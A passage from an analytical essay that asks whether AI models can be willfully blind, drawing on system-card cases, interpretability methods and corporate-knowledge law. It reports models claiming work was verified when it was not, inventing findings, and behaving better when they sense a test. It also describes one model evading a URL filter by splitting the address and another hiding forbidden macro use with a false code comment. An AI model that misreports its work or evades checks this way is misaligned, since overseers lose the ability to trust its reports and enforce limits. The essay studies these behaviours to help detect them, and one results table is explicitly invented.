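Tafveez also asked the models to explain each choice and had another model sort the explanations. That model checked first for strategic ignorance, which meant treating ignorance itself as useful, as in "I'd rather not know". None of the explanations for not looking fit that category. Nearly all of them weighed costs against benefits.

This is some evidence against deliberate avoidance, but the models' explanations did not reliably show what changed their decisions. In one test, Tafveez took borderline cases and replaced the background material with a report, without changing the risk. This reversed between 48% and 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, yet only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned it. Conversely, when Tafveez raised the chance of a problem to 70%, Sonnet nearly always cited the higher risk but changed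 its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez accepts that a model might avoid information without giving that as its reason.

Models also need to act on what they find, and how often they did so was fairly independent of how often they looked. Opus looked most often but halted least often after looking, in 53% of cases. Continuing was often appropriate, because many of Opus's findings were trivial. When a finding warranted a halt, Opus and Sonnet always halted, while GPT-5.5 did so in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%.

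The models could more easily excuse minor problems. After finding a fault that affected 2% of transactions, o3 went ahead, arguing that delay would "sacrifice guaranteed value for a minor, manageable concern". Three of the models often chose a partial fix without saying what it would be. This behavior resembles what Howe and Carroll found but is much milder, and a minor fault may not justify a delay.

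### Checks that Claude said it had run

SAFE explicitly offers the model a check. In ordinary work, models rarely get such an offer, so they have to notice for themselves that something needs checking. The best evidence about this comes from system cards, the reports developers publish on their tests of a new model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers one underlying model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic examined 886 of its staff's day-to-day uses of a nearly final version, and used Claude to find clear problems and group them. In 41 uses (4.6%), the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in three (0.3%), it had invented important details it had never observed. The true rates may be higher, since a correct guess would attract little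 attention.

In one case, a user asked Claude to rebuild a workflow for reporting revenue. Claude ran several checks without running the workflow itself, then told the user it was "verified end-to-end". The user ran it, and it failed immediately.

In another case, Claude was monitoring a new software release and reported "no error signal at all". It had searched for only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under a different name.

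The third case concerned a feature for storing passwords and other credentials. Claude opened a session to test a possible security flaw, did nothing in it, and then reported that one customer's requests might use another's credentials. When the user asked for proof, Claude found that the session was empty and wrote, "the truth is *we never looked*".

These cases meet the second criterion, and Anthropic labels all but the last as skipping verification that would have taken little effort. They also meet the third, because the models either didn't check or checked too little. It is harder to say why. The monitoring case could reflect a lack of curiosity, like that of the landlord in *Giovannetti*. Even in the empty-session case, the model may have left a task unfinished and later written it up as a finding.

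The revenue case is especially hard to explain with the theory that reward teaches models to avoid bad news. If Claude had run the workflow, it would have seen an error message and could have fixed the fault. Even binary grading encourages checks that lead to such repairs. Claude may have skipped the run to save effort. A grader in training may also have accepted the claim "verified end-to-end" without testing it, which would favor claiming to have checked over actually checking.

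In all three cases, the unverified statement made the work look successful by reporting a finished workflow, a healthy release, or a newly found security flaw. Avoidance would produce this pattern, but the cases can't establish the fourth criterion because Anthropic chose them partly for their severity, and an unverified guess that made the work look worse than it was would probably not have seemed worth reporting. They don't address the fifth criterion either, because they all come from a single, nearly final version of the model. On the first criterion, the transcripts don't establish whether the model had an internal sign that its claims were unfounded, although Anthropic has looked at activations in other cases of fabrication.

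### Tests of diligence

Anthropic also gave the same model four kinds of diligence test. It sees no sharp boundary between ignoring a mistake and missing it, but thinks ignoring becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors.

In the first test, the model had to analyze data using existing code that contained a fault or mishandled faulty data. Mythos 5 noticed the problem every time, as Claude Opus 4.8 had, but reported it less directly. In one case, two of 42 user records had no age, and the code made the obvious mistake of counting those users as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and said so. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, calling them a "convention", but told the user that they pulled the averages down.

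In the next test, the model had to summarize a record of coding work that had visibly gone wrong, for example because tests were failing. Anthropic chose records in which the original model had misled the user. Earlier versions of Claude gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 and much better than the other versions. In some runs the user's message was neutral, and in others it began by praising the work. Comparing the results from these two kinds of runs would come close to testing the fourth criterion, since praise makes the bad news less welcome without changing the evidence.

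The third test consisted of questions about code that looked easy to answer but required the model to trace the answer through several files. Mythos 5 got all but one right, nearly matching Opus 4.8.

The last test used a command-line tool that the model had not seen in training. When Mythos 5 had no way to look up the right command, it admitted every time that it didn't know the command. When the user supplied a subtly wrong example from a colleague and the model could check it with tools, Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. It was more likely to run the faulty command and correct itself afterwards, whereas Opus tended to read the documentation first. This is careless but hardly avoidance, because running the command can also show that it's wrong.

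The results of a separate test in the same card were less reassuring. Anthropic asked the models to do things like run code or read a file without giving them the necessary tools. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, against 95% for Opus 4.8. In a related test, the prompt referred to something that wasn't there, such as a missing attachment, and Mythos 5 avoided inventing it 82% of the time, against 91% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic connects this to Mythos 5's greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also helped it get more factual questions right. One would expect this tradeoff if training favors attempting an answer over admitting it can't, although the comparison is between two models, not between stages of training.

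So the model did well on short tasks with the evidence close at hand, and less well in long stretches of real work. Anthropic warns that its diligence tests are simple and short, and that these failures are most likely in long tasks. In a long task, the model has to decide to look for evidence that a short test often puts in front of it.

### Have later models improved?

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. It reports that, in internal use, the new model still often stated guesses as facts when they would have been easy to check, exaggerated how complete its work was, and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic describes the model's weaknesses as more modest than those of some earlier models, but gives no counts to compare with the 41 and 16 from June.

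The card reports that Anthropic screened training episodes for cases in which the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On tasks that the models had in common, it found such contradictions in 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and in 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These would include a model claiming to have run a test it never ran, but not a model sincerely reporting a guess it should have checked. The decline means that later models contradict their own records less often, but not necessarily that they check more.

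Anthropic also tested the model in about 4,100 simulated investigations, in which one AI model sets up situations and another judges the behavior. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. The card also has a new measure of motivated reasoning, defined as reaching conclusions that suit the task and that shift when the task changes. This definition is unusually close to the fourth criterion. Mythos 5.1 showed less motivated reasoning than Mythos 5 and about as much as Claude Opus 5. But the measure covers many kinds of convenient conclusion, such as deciding that a real system is only a simulation, and doesn't single out conclusions about what the model can do.

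Improvements like these are hard to interpret if models can tell they are being tested. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic used tools for reading activations and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 35% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

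An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A model that behaves this differently under observation could carry out checks during an audit that it skips in ordinary use.

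peralice, who calls the results very tentative, at first thought that Fable 5.2 was almost unbelievably honest. On closer inspection, some of its reports gave numbers that differed from the ones in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did. Those errors don't need a skipped search to explain them, because the model had written the code itself. They could be lies, or slips that rereading a few lines would have caught.

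## What evidence from inside a model could show that it "knew"?

A model's false report could be a lie, a slip or the product of a skipped check, depending on what the model's computation contained when it wrote the report. Researchers can examine that computation, but the evidence they find varies a lot in strength.

The weakest useful finding is that a probe can read the relevant information from the activations. It is better evidence if the probe responds to that information and not to something that usually accompanies it. Better still is an experiment in which changing the information changes what the model does. The best evidence is a model that uses or reports the information when it loses nothing by doing so. (The order is rough, since a careful probe can be worth more than a sloppy experiment.)

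### Can a probe read it?

To build a probe for failure, researchers record a model's activations on thousands of questions, label each question by whether the model then answered it correctly, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier works on new questions, the activations presumably contain information that predicts failure, although a flexible classifier can also do well by memorizing.

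*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect when a probe is memorizing words instead of reading information from the model. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as type 7 and "run" as type 2, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. ELMo could not have encoded labels the researchers had just invented, so any success had to come from the probe memorizing words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that popular probes were not selective.

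For the birthday questions, researchers could randomly label each person "will fail" or "will succeed", then test the probe on different questions about the same people. If it scored 88% on real failures and 85% on the random labels, its success would mostly come from recognizing names.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present in the model. That doesn't establish that the model "knew" it, just as finding a knife with an airport scanner doesn't establish that the suitcase's owner remembered it was there.

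### Is it the right information?

A probe may also detect something that only correlates with what researchers are looking for. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two existing methods for reading whether a model takes a statement to be true. One of the probes had learned only from sentences without the word "not", such as "Paris is the capital of France". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reports that adding negated sentences about common facts cut its accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. Training the probe on some other negated sentences didn't fix this. Inserting "not" into a sentence should reverse a truth probe's output, so this one had probably learned something else, such as how well the words in a sentence go together.

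They also object more generally that researchers can only train a truth probe on statements already known to be true or false, and the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. Collecting more statements of the same kind won't separate these properties.

*Truth Is Universal* addresses the specific failure with a classifier that distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95%. But the general objection still applies. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector* points out that researchers often validate these detectors on data closely related to the training data. *Did You Lie* reports a harder test with 13 reasoning models that researchers had trained to lie. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. When the lying came from training,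 every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. Willful blindness would also come from training, so the second result is more relevant.

A truth probe can also miss deception that involves no false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead with statements that are not false. Anthropic similarly warns that a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, a model that ran one easy test and avoided the hard one could write "every test I ran passed".

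Inability is easier to study than truth in one respect, because it varies between models and the truth of a statement doesn't. A question that one model can't answer may be easy for another, so researchers can use the comparison between models that Kadavath and colleagues made to check that a probe isn't just detecting how difficult the question is.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation in a model belief-like. Each condition is a matter of degree. The last column shows how they apply to an inability signal.

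| Condition | What it requires | For an inability signal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | The model mostly fails the questions that the signal marks as likely failures |
| Coherence | Readings stay consistent across rewording, negation and combination | "When was she born?" and "What is her date of birth?" get the same prediction |
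| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | A probe trained on birthdays also works on counting letters |
| Use | The representation guides what the model outputs | Changing the signal changes what the model does |

The signals found so far do worst on uniformity. The probes that Jafar and colleagues tested lost all their predictive power when moved from medical questions to questions about a passage. A model might have several narrow signals of inability, in which case a probe for one would be little help in detecting the others.

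Some critics think that no test of this kind could succeed, because a language model only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that these critics confuse what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but we still track the truth in some domains because doing so helps us reproduce. They leave open whether any current model meets their conditions.

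If a willfully blind model's inability signal has no influence on its answer, the signal seems to fail the condition of use, and calling it a suspicion would be a stretch. But the signal could still influence something else, such as whether the model runs a check, so researchers would have to look for its effect there.

### Does changing it change behavior?

Some of the most careful recent steering work concerns a different kind of hidden information, a model's unstated awareness of a grader. While training a version of Claude Mythos 5 on coding tasks, Anthropic found signs in the model's activations that it was taking a grader into account, though it almost never wrote about one. To test whether this mattered, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and of versions that added that the work would be graded or that the assistant was exploiting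 an AI judge. They used the difference between the recordings as a direction for grader awareness and pushed the model's activations away from it.

The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell, most of all with the direction that described exploiting the judge in the most detail. So the activations helped produce habits that the grader rewarded.

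Any push can disturb a model, regardless of what the push represents, so the researchers built a control direction from two irrelevant sentences, one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. A push that is too strong can also ruin the text, so they kept theirs weak enough to make this negligible.

Other errors are harder to rule out. A direction may represent several ideas at once, so a push against "I am being graded" may also weaken "I should be formal". A failed push also doesn't show that the model ignores the information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to change the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse". They succeeded only about half the time, perhaps because the plan mattered more at a different layer or was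 spread over several words.

### Does the model use it when honesty is free?

A person who knows that he can't remember a birthday can decline to bet on the date, look it up, or tell a friend he's forgotten. A model that does similar things when they carry no penalty has information about its own ignorance in a form that can guide its behavior generally. If it then states the same date confidently when an admission would lose points, a lack of that information is a poor explanation. OpenAI's experiment with separately rewarded confessions comes close to this test, except that the model confessed after it answered.

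Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that bets can reveal what a model believes, because a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. Their objection was stronger in 2024, before Barkan and colleagues found that models choose tasks fairly rationally given their own estimates of success, and Tafveez found that imaginary points change whether models look at evidence. A bet is informative if the model's choices depend on the stakes, and researchers can first test for that with questions whose answers the model clearly knows.

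Asking the model directly may not reveal what it knew when it answered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation. Similarly, a courier may say he should have known once the police have opened the suitcase, but that doesn't tell them what he suspected at the airport. The model may also answer dishonestly.

Researchers can copy a conversation just before the model answers, ask about its confidence in one copy, and let it answer in the other, so that the question doesn't affect the answer. They can also give the same transcript to a different model. If that model judges the answer equally doubtful, the first model's report may come from reading the text rather than from anything it had computed about its own limits.

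### What Anthropic found inside Claude

The strongest published case that a model "knew" something it didn't write comes from Anthropic's 2026 system cards. For the model released in June, Anthropic trained probes for dishonesty, cheating on rewards, awareness of being tested and several emotions, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training. A Claude-based system grouped the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the worst of these. Anthropic did not use the scores directly as a training signal. This matters because a model trained to lower a probe's score might learn to hide the information and keep the behavior.

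Another Claude-based investigator then examined the concerning transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into text. It consists of two language models. The first receives a single activation vector, a list of numbers from inside the model at one point in the text, and writes a short description of it. The second tries to reproduce the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reproductions, so the description has to carry information about the vector.

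In one simulated task, Claude Mythos 5 needed figures from a public website, but its instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected its first request. It wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognize. Its activations, translated into text, included the phrase "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

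In another conversation, a placeholder had replaced an image, and the model still described the missing image in detail. The translations repeatedly described the model as fabricating.

In a third case, the finished solution to a coding task was available in the project's history, and nothing forbade looking at it. The model copied a choice from the solution, justified it in its reasoning as ordinary engineering, and didn't mention the source in its report. At the point where the model justified the choice, one translation described reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader.

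The September card has an example closer to the unfinished checks in ordinary use. An early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. According to Anthropic, the translations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". The card lists this as one of several recurring patterns. In another, the model left out a caveat it internally treated as important. In a third, it seemed to have settled on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it, which resembles the early commitment that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes detected.

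Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April, is another example. The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes a translation that describes the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

The split web address would be persuasive even without the translations, since there is no other obvious reason to write an address in pieces. The cases of the missing image and the game depend much more on the translations. If the translations are right, both cases look like lying rather than willful blindness, because the model had no image to inspect and no tool for running the game, so it had no check to avoid.

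The closest example of a skipped check is a literature search from the June card. A user asked Claude to search a collection exhaustively and take its time. Claude made one tool call, declared that there were no relevant papers, and stopped. The translations contained references to running out of budget, but the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic infers that the model stopped partly because of a mistaken association with a nearly exhausted budget. On that reading, the model was saving effort unnecessarily, and nothing suggests that it was avoiding what the search would find.

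### How far can one trust the translations?

The translations often contain plainly false statements, and Anthropic doesn't treat them as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that, for the Claude Opus 4.6 translator, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about a detail.

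These figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading, because researchers can verify those. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over details and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring words. By those standards, repeated references to fabrication are better evidence than one striking phrase.

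A deeper worry is that the translator is first trained on guesses. It produces nonsense without this preparation, so the researchers start by showing it descriptions from another Claude model, which has read a piece of text and imagined what a language model would be thinking at that point. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tests how much these guesses matter, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. Reassuringly, when the paper's researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, further training removed it quickly.

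They then asked Claude to make the guesses false. The translator that learned from these guesses made implausible claims 99.3% of the time, but its descriptions still let the second model recover 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normally prepared translator. So a false description can still allow good reconstruction. One explanation is that almost all of the useful information was in the final part of each description, which quotes the last word of the text correctly even when everything else is invented. The normally prepared translator also did poorly, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible at the end of training. The Claude translators are far more accurate, so the experiment casts more doubt on the method's logic than on any particular Claude result.

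Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have independent support for one use of the method, detecting when a model believes it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, steered the model toward and away from awareness of testing, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Mentions of testing in the translations rose and fell as expected. But the translations didn't give a calibrated measure. If 20% of transcripts show awareness, it doesn't follow that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

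A reading of "fabricated" needs its own validation. The activations may represent that there is no image and that the current sentence describes one, without representing that the description is false. The translator is itself a capable language model and could infer that on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in general terms. One could test for it by steering against the supposed awareness of fabrication and checking whether the model invents more, less or the same amount.

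The timing of a reading also matters. In another of their examples, the researchers rigged a calculator tool that Claude Opus 4.6 had to use, so that it returned 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The translations referred to deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, and the researchers interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. Similarly, a suspicion that appears only after a model has skipped a check can't be the reason the model skipped it.

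### How often would a detector be right?

Suppose a probe catches 90% of the cases in which a model knew its answer was false and raises a false alarm on 2% of other answers. The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how common such cases are. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 answers.

| True cases | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
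| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

Developers often test detectors on sets in which about half the cases are true, and there this probe would look excellent. In ordinary use, where perhaps one answer in a hundred is a true case, more than two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong. (This is no criticism of the probe, which has raised the probability from 1% to 31%.)

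American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. An alarm that is right 31% of the time doesn't meet that standard by itself, while one that is right 92% of the time easily does. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt and generally refuse to put a number on it. The maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer implies a threshold of about 91%, if it means that the second error is ten times worse than the first. The 92% alarm would just pass, but many people would still hesitate to convict on evidence that is wrong 8% of the time.

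For 95% of its alarms to be correct when only 1% of answers are true cases, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,000. Alternatively, researchers could add a second detector with the same error rates. If the two made mistakes independently, they would be right 95% of the time when both raised an alarm. But two probes trained on the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. If an investigator obtains a translation because a probe raised an alarm, the translation adds even less evidence when both respond to the same misleading feature of the activations.

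Checking many points in a transcript raises the chance of a false alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any one point did. With a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% per point, about 5% of transcripts without awareness would be counted by mistake. Their check on ordinary coding sessions flagged two out of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests.

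### Would a court admit it?

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. The main precedent is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court considered expert testimony that a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The Court told judges to consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. The evidence must also be relevant to the question in dispute. Since 2023, the federal rule on expert testimony has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the evidence more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

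Courts have faced a similar problem with lie detectors. The older test for admitting scientific evidence, general acceptance in the field, came from a 1923 case in which a court excluded the results of a lie detector based on blood pressure. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a military ban on polygraph evidence, partly because experts did not agree that polygraphs were reliable.

A simple probe would do fairly well on testing, because it is a fixed calculation that the other side's expert could run on new examples. Its weak point would be the error rate, since a rate measured on trivia questions, or on models told to lie, may not hold for the model and task in the lawsuit. Fit would be a problem for a truth probe if the dispute was about whether the model had a sign that it couldn't do the work.

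Translated activations would be harder to admit in court. Researchers know roughly how often the translations misdescribe a text but not how often they misdescribe a model's reasons, and the result may depend on the layer, words and number of samples an expert chose. A judge could reasonably exclude a single vivid translation but admit a study that compared thousands of them under fixed rules. Investigators at a company can use weaker evidence, because they only need a good reason to look further. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly recommend using the tool this way, to generate hypotheses that are then tested by other means.

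### When there is no knowledge to find

Willful blindness is harder to detect than lying, because a model that successfully avoids learning something has no knowledge of it to detect. When Claude reported a revenue workflow as "verified end-to-end" without running it, the error message that a run would have produced did not yet exist, so no probe could have found it in the activations. Courts face the same difficulty with a courier who never opens the suitcase.

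Researchers can look for the suspicion and its effect on checking. The two-part test concerns belief in a high probability, so a probe's estimates have to be calibrated as well as rank questions correctly. Researchers also need a comparison, because a single skipped check looks the same whether the cause is avoidance, saving effort or indifference.

One experiment could supply most of this evidence. Researchers would train a small open model on factual questions and give it a tool it can use without penalty, which reports whether a draft answer is right but never gives the right answer. If the tool reports that the draft is wrong, the model would have to say that it doesn't know, which scores 0. The grader would mistakenly accept a tenth of wrong answers.

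Under these rules, avoiding the check raises the model's average score mainly when the model is likely to be wrong. On a question it gets right 5% of the time, it averages 0.145 points (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) if it answers without checking and 0.05 if it checks first. On a question it gets right 95% of the time, the averages are 0.955 and 0.95. A second copy of the model would train with a grader that makes no mistakes, so that avoiding the check doesn't raise its score.

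The researchers would save checkpoints throughout training and test each one on new questions. At every checkpoint, a probe would estimate the chance of failure before the model decides whether to check. The probe would have to pass the controls described above, and the researchers would leave out questions on which the model is confidently wrong. They would use the prompt to tell the model that a failed check has no effect on the score in the harmless condition, but means admitting ignorance and losing the point in the penalized condition. The check would take the same effort in both.

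The table gives invented results that would point to willful blindness. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which the model runs the check.

| Questions and condition | Before training | Halfway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts failure, check harmless | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| Probe predicts failure, check costly | 84 | 55 | 22 |
| Probe predicts success, check harmless | 88 | 87 | 86 |
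| Probe predicts success, check costly | 87 | 84 | 80 |

The difference between the harmless and costly conditions grows from 6 points to 65 on the questions the model will probably fail, and from 1 point to 6 on the others. The copy with the accurate grader should show no such growth. If checking fell equally in all four rows, the model would have learned to save effort. If the probe stopped predicting failure, even after the researchers retrained the probe, training would have blinded the model. If the model kept checking but ignored the results, it would be either lying or blind at a later stage. To tell which, the researchers would need to see whether the results affected anything else the model did.

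Steering would test whether the model's suspicion that it can't answer causes it to avoid checking. Strengthening its internal signal of inability after full training should make it check more often when checking carries no penalty and less often when it does. Neither laziness nor ordinary caution predicts both effects. The researchers could also let the model hand a question to another system without penalty. If it hands over the same questions it avoids checking, it can act on its suspicion when honesty isn't penalized.

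With 500 questions in each cell, chance would move the growth in the gap by several points. It could therefore explain a gap that widened by 5 points, but not the growth of 59 points in the example. Mistakes by the probe would matter less here than in a trial over a single answer. If a tenth of the questions in the first two rows involved no suspicion, they would mostly make the gap look smaller than it is.

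A positive result would show that training had produced the disposition in one model, under rules designed to produce it. Finding the same disposition in a commercial system would require access to its activations, checkpoints and a record of what its training rewarded, and normally only the developer has all three.

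## If a model was trained not to look, is the blindness its developer's?

The developer also chose the reward, so if training taught a model to avoid checks, the developer caused that. But making a model blind is different from being willfully blind. A developer that scores answers 1 or 0 for simplicity may not know that its model has stopped checking. A developer might also deliberately avoid finding out how often its model makes false claims, even if the model's errors are all innocent. Although a company has no mind to examine, a court would therefore have to ask what the developer itself knew or suspected.

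### How a company knows something

American courts usually start with employees when deciding what a company did or knew. In *New York Central* (1909), prosecutors charged a railroad and its assistant traffic manager with paying illegal rebates to favored shippers. *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for lawyers, explains that the Supreme Court held that a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Courts attribute employees' knowledge to the company in much the same way. If a safety engineer learns at work that a model falsely reports having finished tasks, the company probably knows it too.

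English courts have traditionally looked to more senior people, those who act as the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a store manager failed to notice that the shelves no longer held the washing powder advertised at a reduced price. The House of Lords did not treat his failure as Tesco's. This approach protects a company from the mistakes of junior staff, but it also favors executives who keep bad news from reaching them.

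Sometimes no single employee knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank didn't file the reports the law required. The judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

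Critics object that combining employees' knowledge can create a guilty mind out of innocent ones. In 2010, another federal appeals court refused to let a jury do this to find that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), argued that lawyers had read too much into the bank case, which was really about willful blindness. Their reading has some support, because the jury also had to find that the bank broke the law willfully. Prosecutors could show this by proving that the bank as an organization had consciously avoided learning about the requirements.

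### Does a company's mind include its software?

All of these rules assume the knowledge is in somebody's head. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that companies could escape liability by moving decisions from employees to algorithms. He borrows a theory from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a notebook can be part of the mind of a forgetful person who relies on it as others rely on memory. Diamantis argues by analogy that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

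This works well for a warning in a log that anyone at the company could open. It is less convincing for an inability signal in a model's activations, because nobody can read the signal the way the forgetful man reads his notebook. Someone must first build a probe, and the probe may be wrong.

It is also unclear whose mind the model would extend. A bank that uses another company's model in its customer service chatbot relies on the model's answers, but usually only the developer can examine the model's activations. Diamantis's approach might then treat the bank as knowing something it had no way to find out.

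### Putting a number on what a company could find out

*Operationalising Extended Cognition*, by Elija Perrier, tries to measure how accessible a fact was to a company. Each available way of checking the fact gets a score:

score = 1/(1 + time/reference time) × (1 − error rate).

The reference time depends on the context. If it is ten minutes, a check that takes one minute and has a 5% error rate scores 1/1.1 × 0.95, or 0.86. A check that takes an hour and has a 20% error rate scores 1/7 × 0.8, or 0.11. The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available check.

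The error rate combines mistakes in finding information, summarizing it and verifying the result. If each step independently goes wrong 5% of the time, the total error rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Perrier recommends using a cautious upper estimate of each rate, based on tests under realistic conditions.

He then connects the scores to legal categories. The thresholds would vary with the stakes and the legal standard.

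| Category | What the company did | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Ran the check | The check was fast and reliable enough to meet a high threshold |
| Constructive knowledge (it should have known) | Failed to run an available check | The best available check met a threshold of reasonableness |
| Willful blindness | Deliberately chose not to run a check, or set up its systems to avoid running it | The check scored close to 1 |
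| Recklessness | Relied on a system despite evidence that it was unreliable, or without testing it at all | The system's score was far too low |
| Negligence | Failed to build adequate ways of learning about important risks | Few of the important facts had adequate scores |

The score depends heavily on the reference time. In one of Perrier's simulations, an old-fashioned company searched 62 documents by keyword and correctly found the fact it was looking for in 5.9 seconds. With a reference time of about ten seconds, the search scored 0.63, below the threshold of 0.7, so under the formula the company did not know the fact it had just found. With a reference time of ten minutes, the same search would have scored 0.99.

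A more basic objection is that a high score proves only that the company could have known, not that it chose not to know. A large company could run thousands of one-minute checks on its records, most of them about things that nobody there has any reason to suspect. The formula doesn't account for suspicion or for why a check didn't happen. As checks get easier, more unasked questions will score close to 1, even if people are no more deliberate in failing to ask them.

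Perrier partly accepts this, since he requires a deliberate choice as well as a high score. In one of his examples, a data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect in a drug trial, and a manager who fears losing regulatory approval tells her not to investigate. The email or conversation containing that instruction is the main evidence of a deliberate choice. The score still helps show that a check was available and rebut a company's claim that finding out would have taken months.

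### Three developers

Imagine three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that sell coding agents. Each agent sometimes reports that its work succeeded when it didn't. A test of how often this happens takes five hours and has a 5% error rate. If the reference time is a week, the test scores 0.92 for all three companies, even though they behave very differently.

Alder has never measured false claims of success, and nobody there has considered doing so. Under Perrier's scheme, Alder probably has constructive knowledge. It may also be negligent, because Anthropic and OpenAI have published such measurements, and a reasonable developer would know that the problem exists. But Alder isn't willfully blind, just as the landlord in *Giovannetti* wasn't willfully blind for never turning off the main road.

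Every developer in 2026 suspects that its agents sometimes make false claims, but a lawsuit would normally depend on something more specific, such as whether Alder's agent made them much more often than its advertising implied. Alder's people may have no opinion about that. The *Heredia* majority made a similar point about FedEx, which knows that some packages contain drugs without believing that any particular one does.

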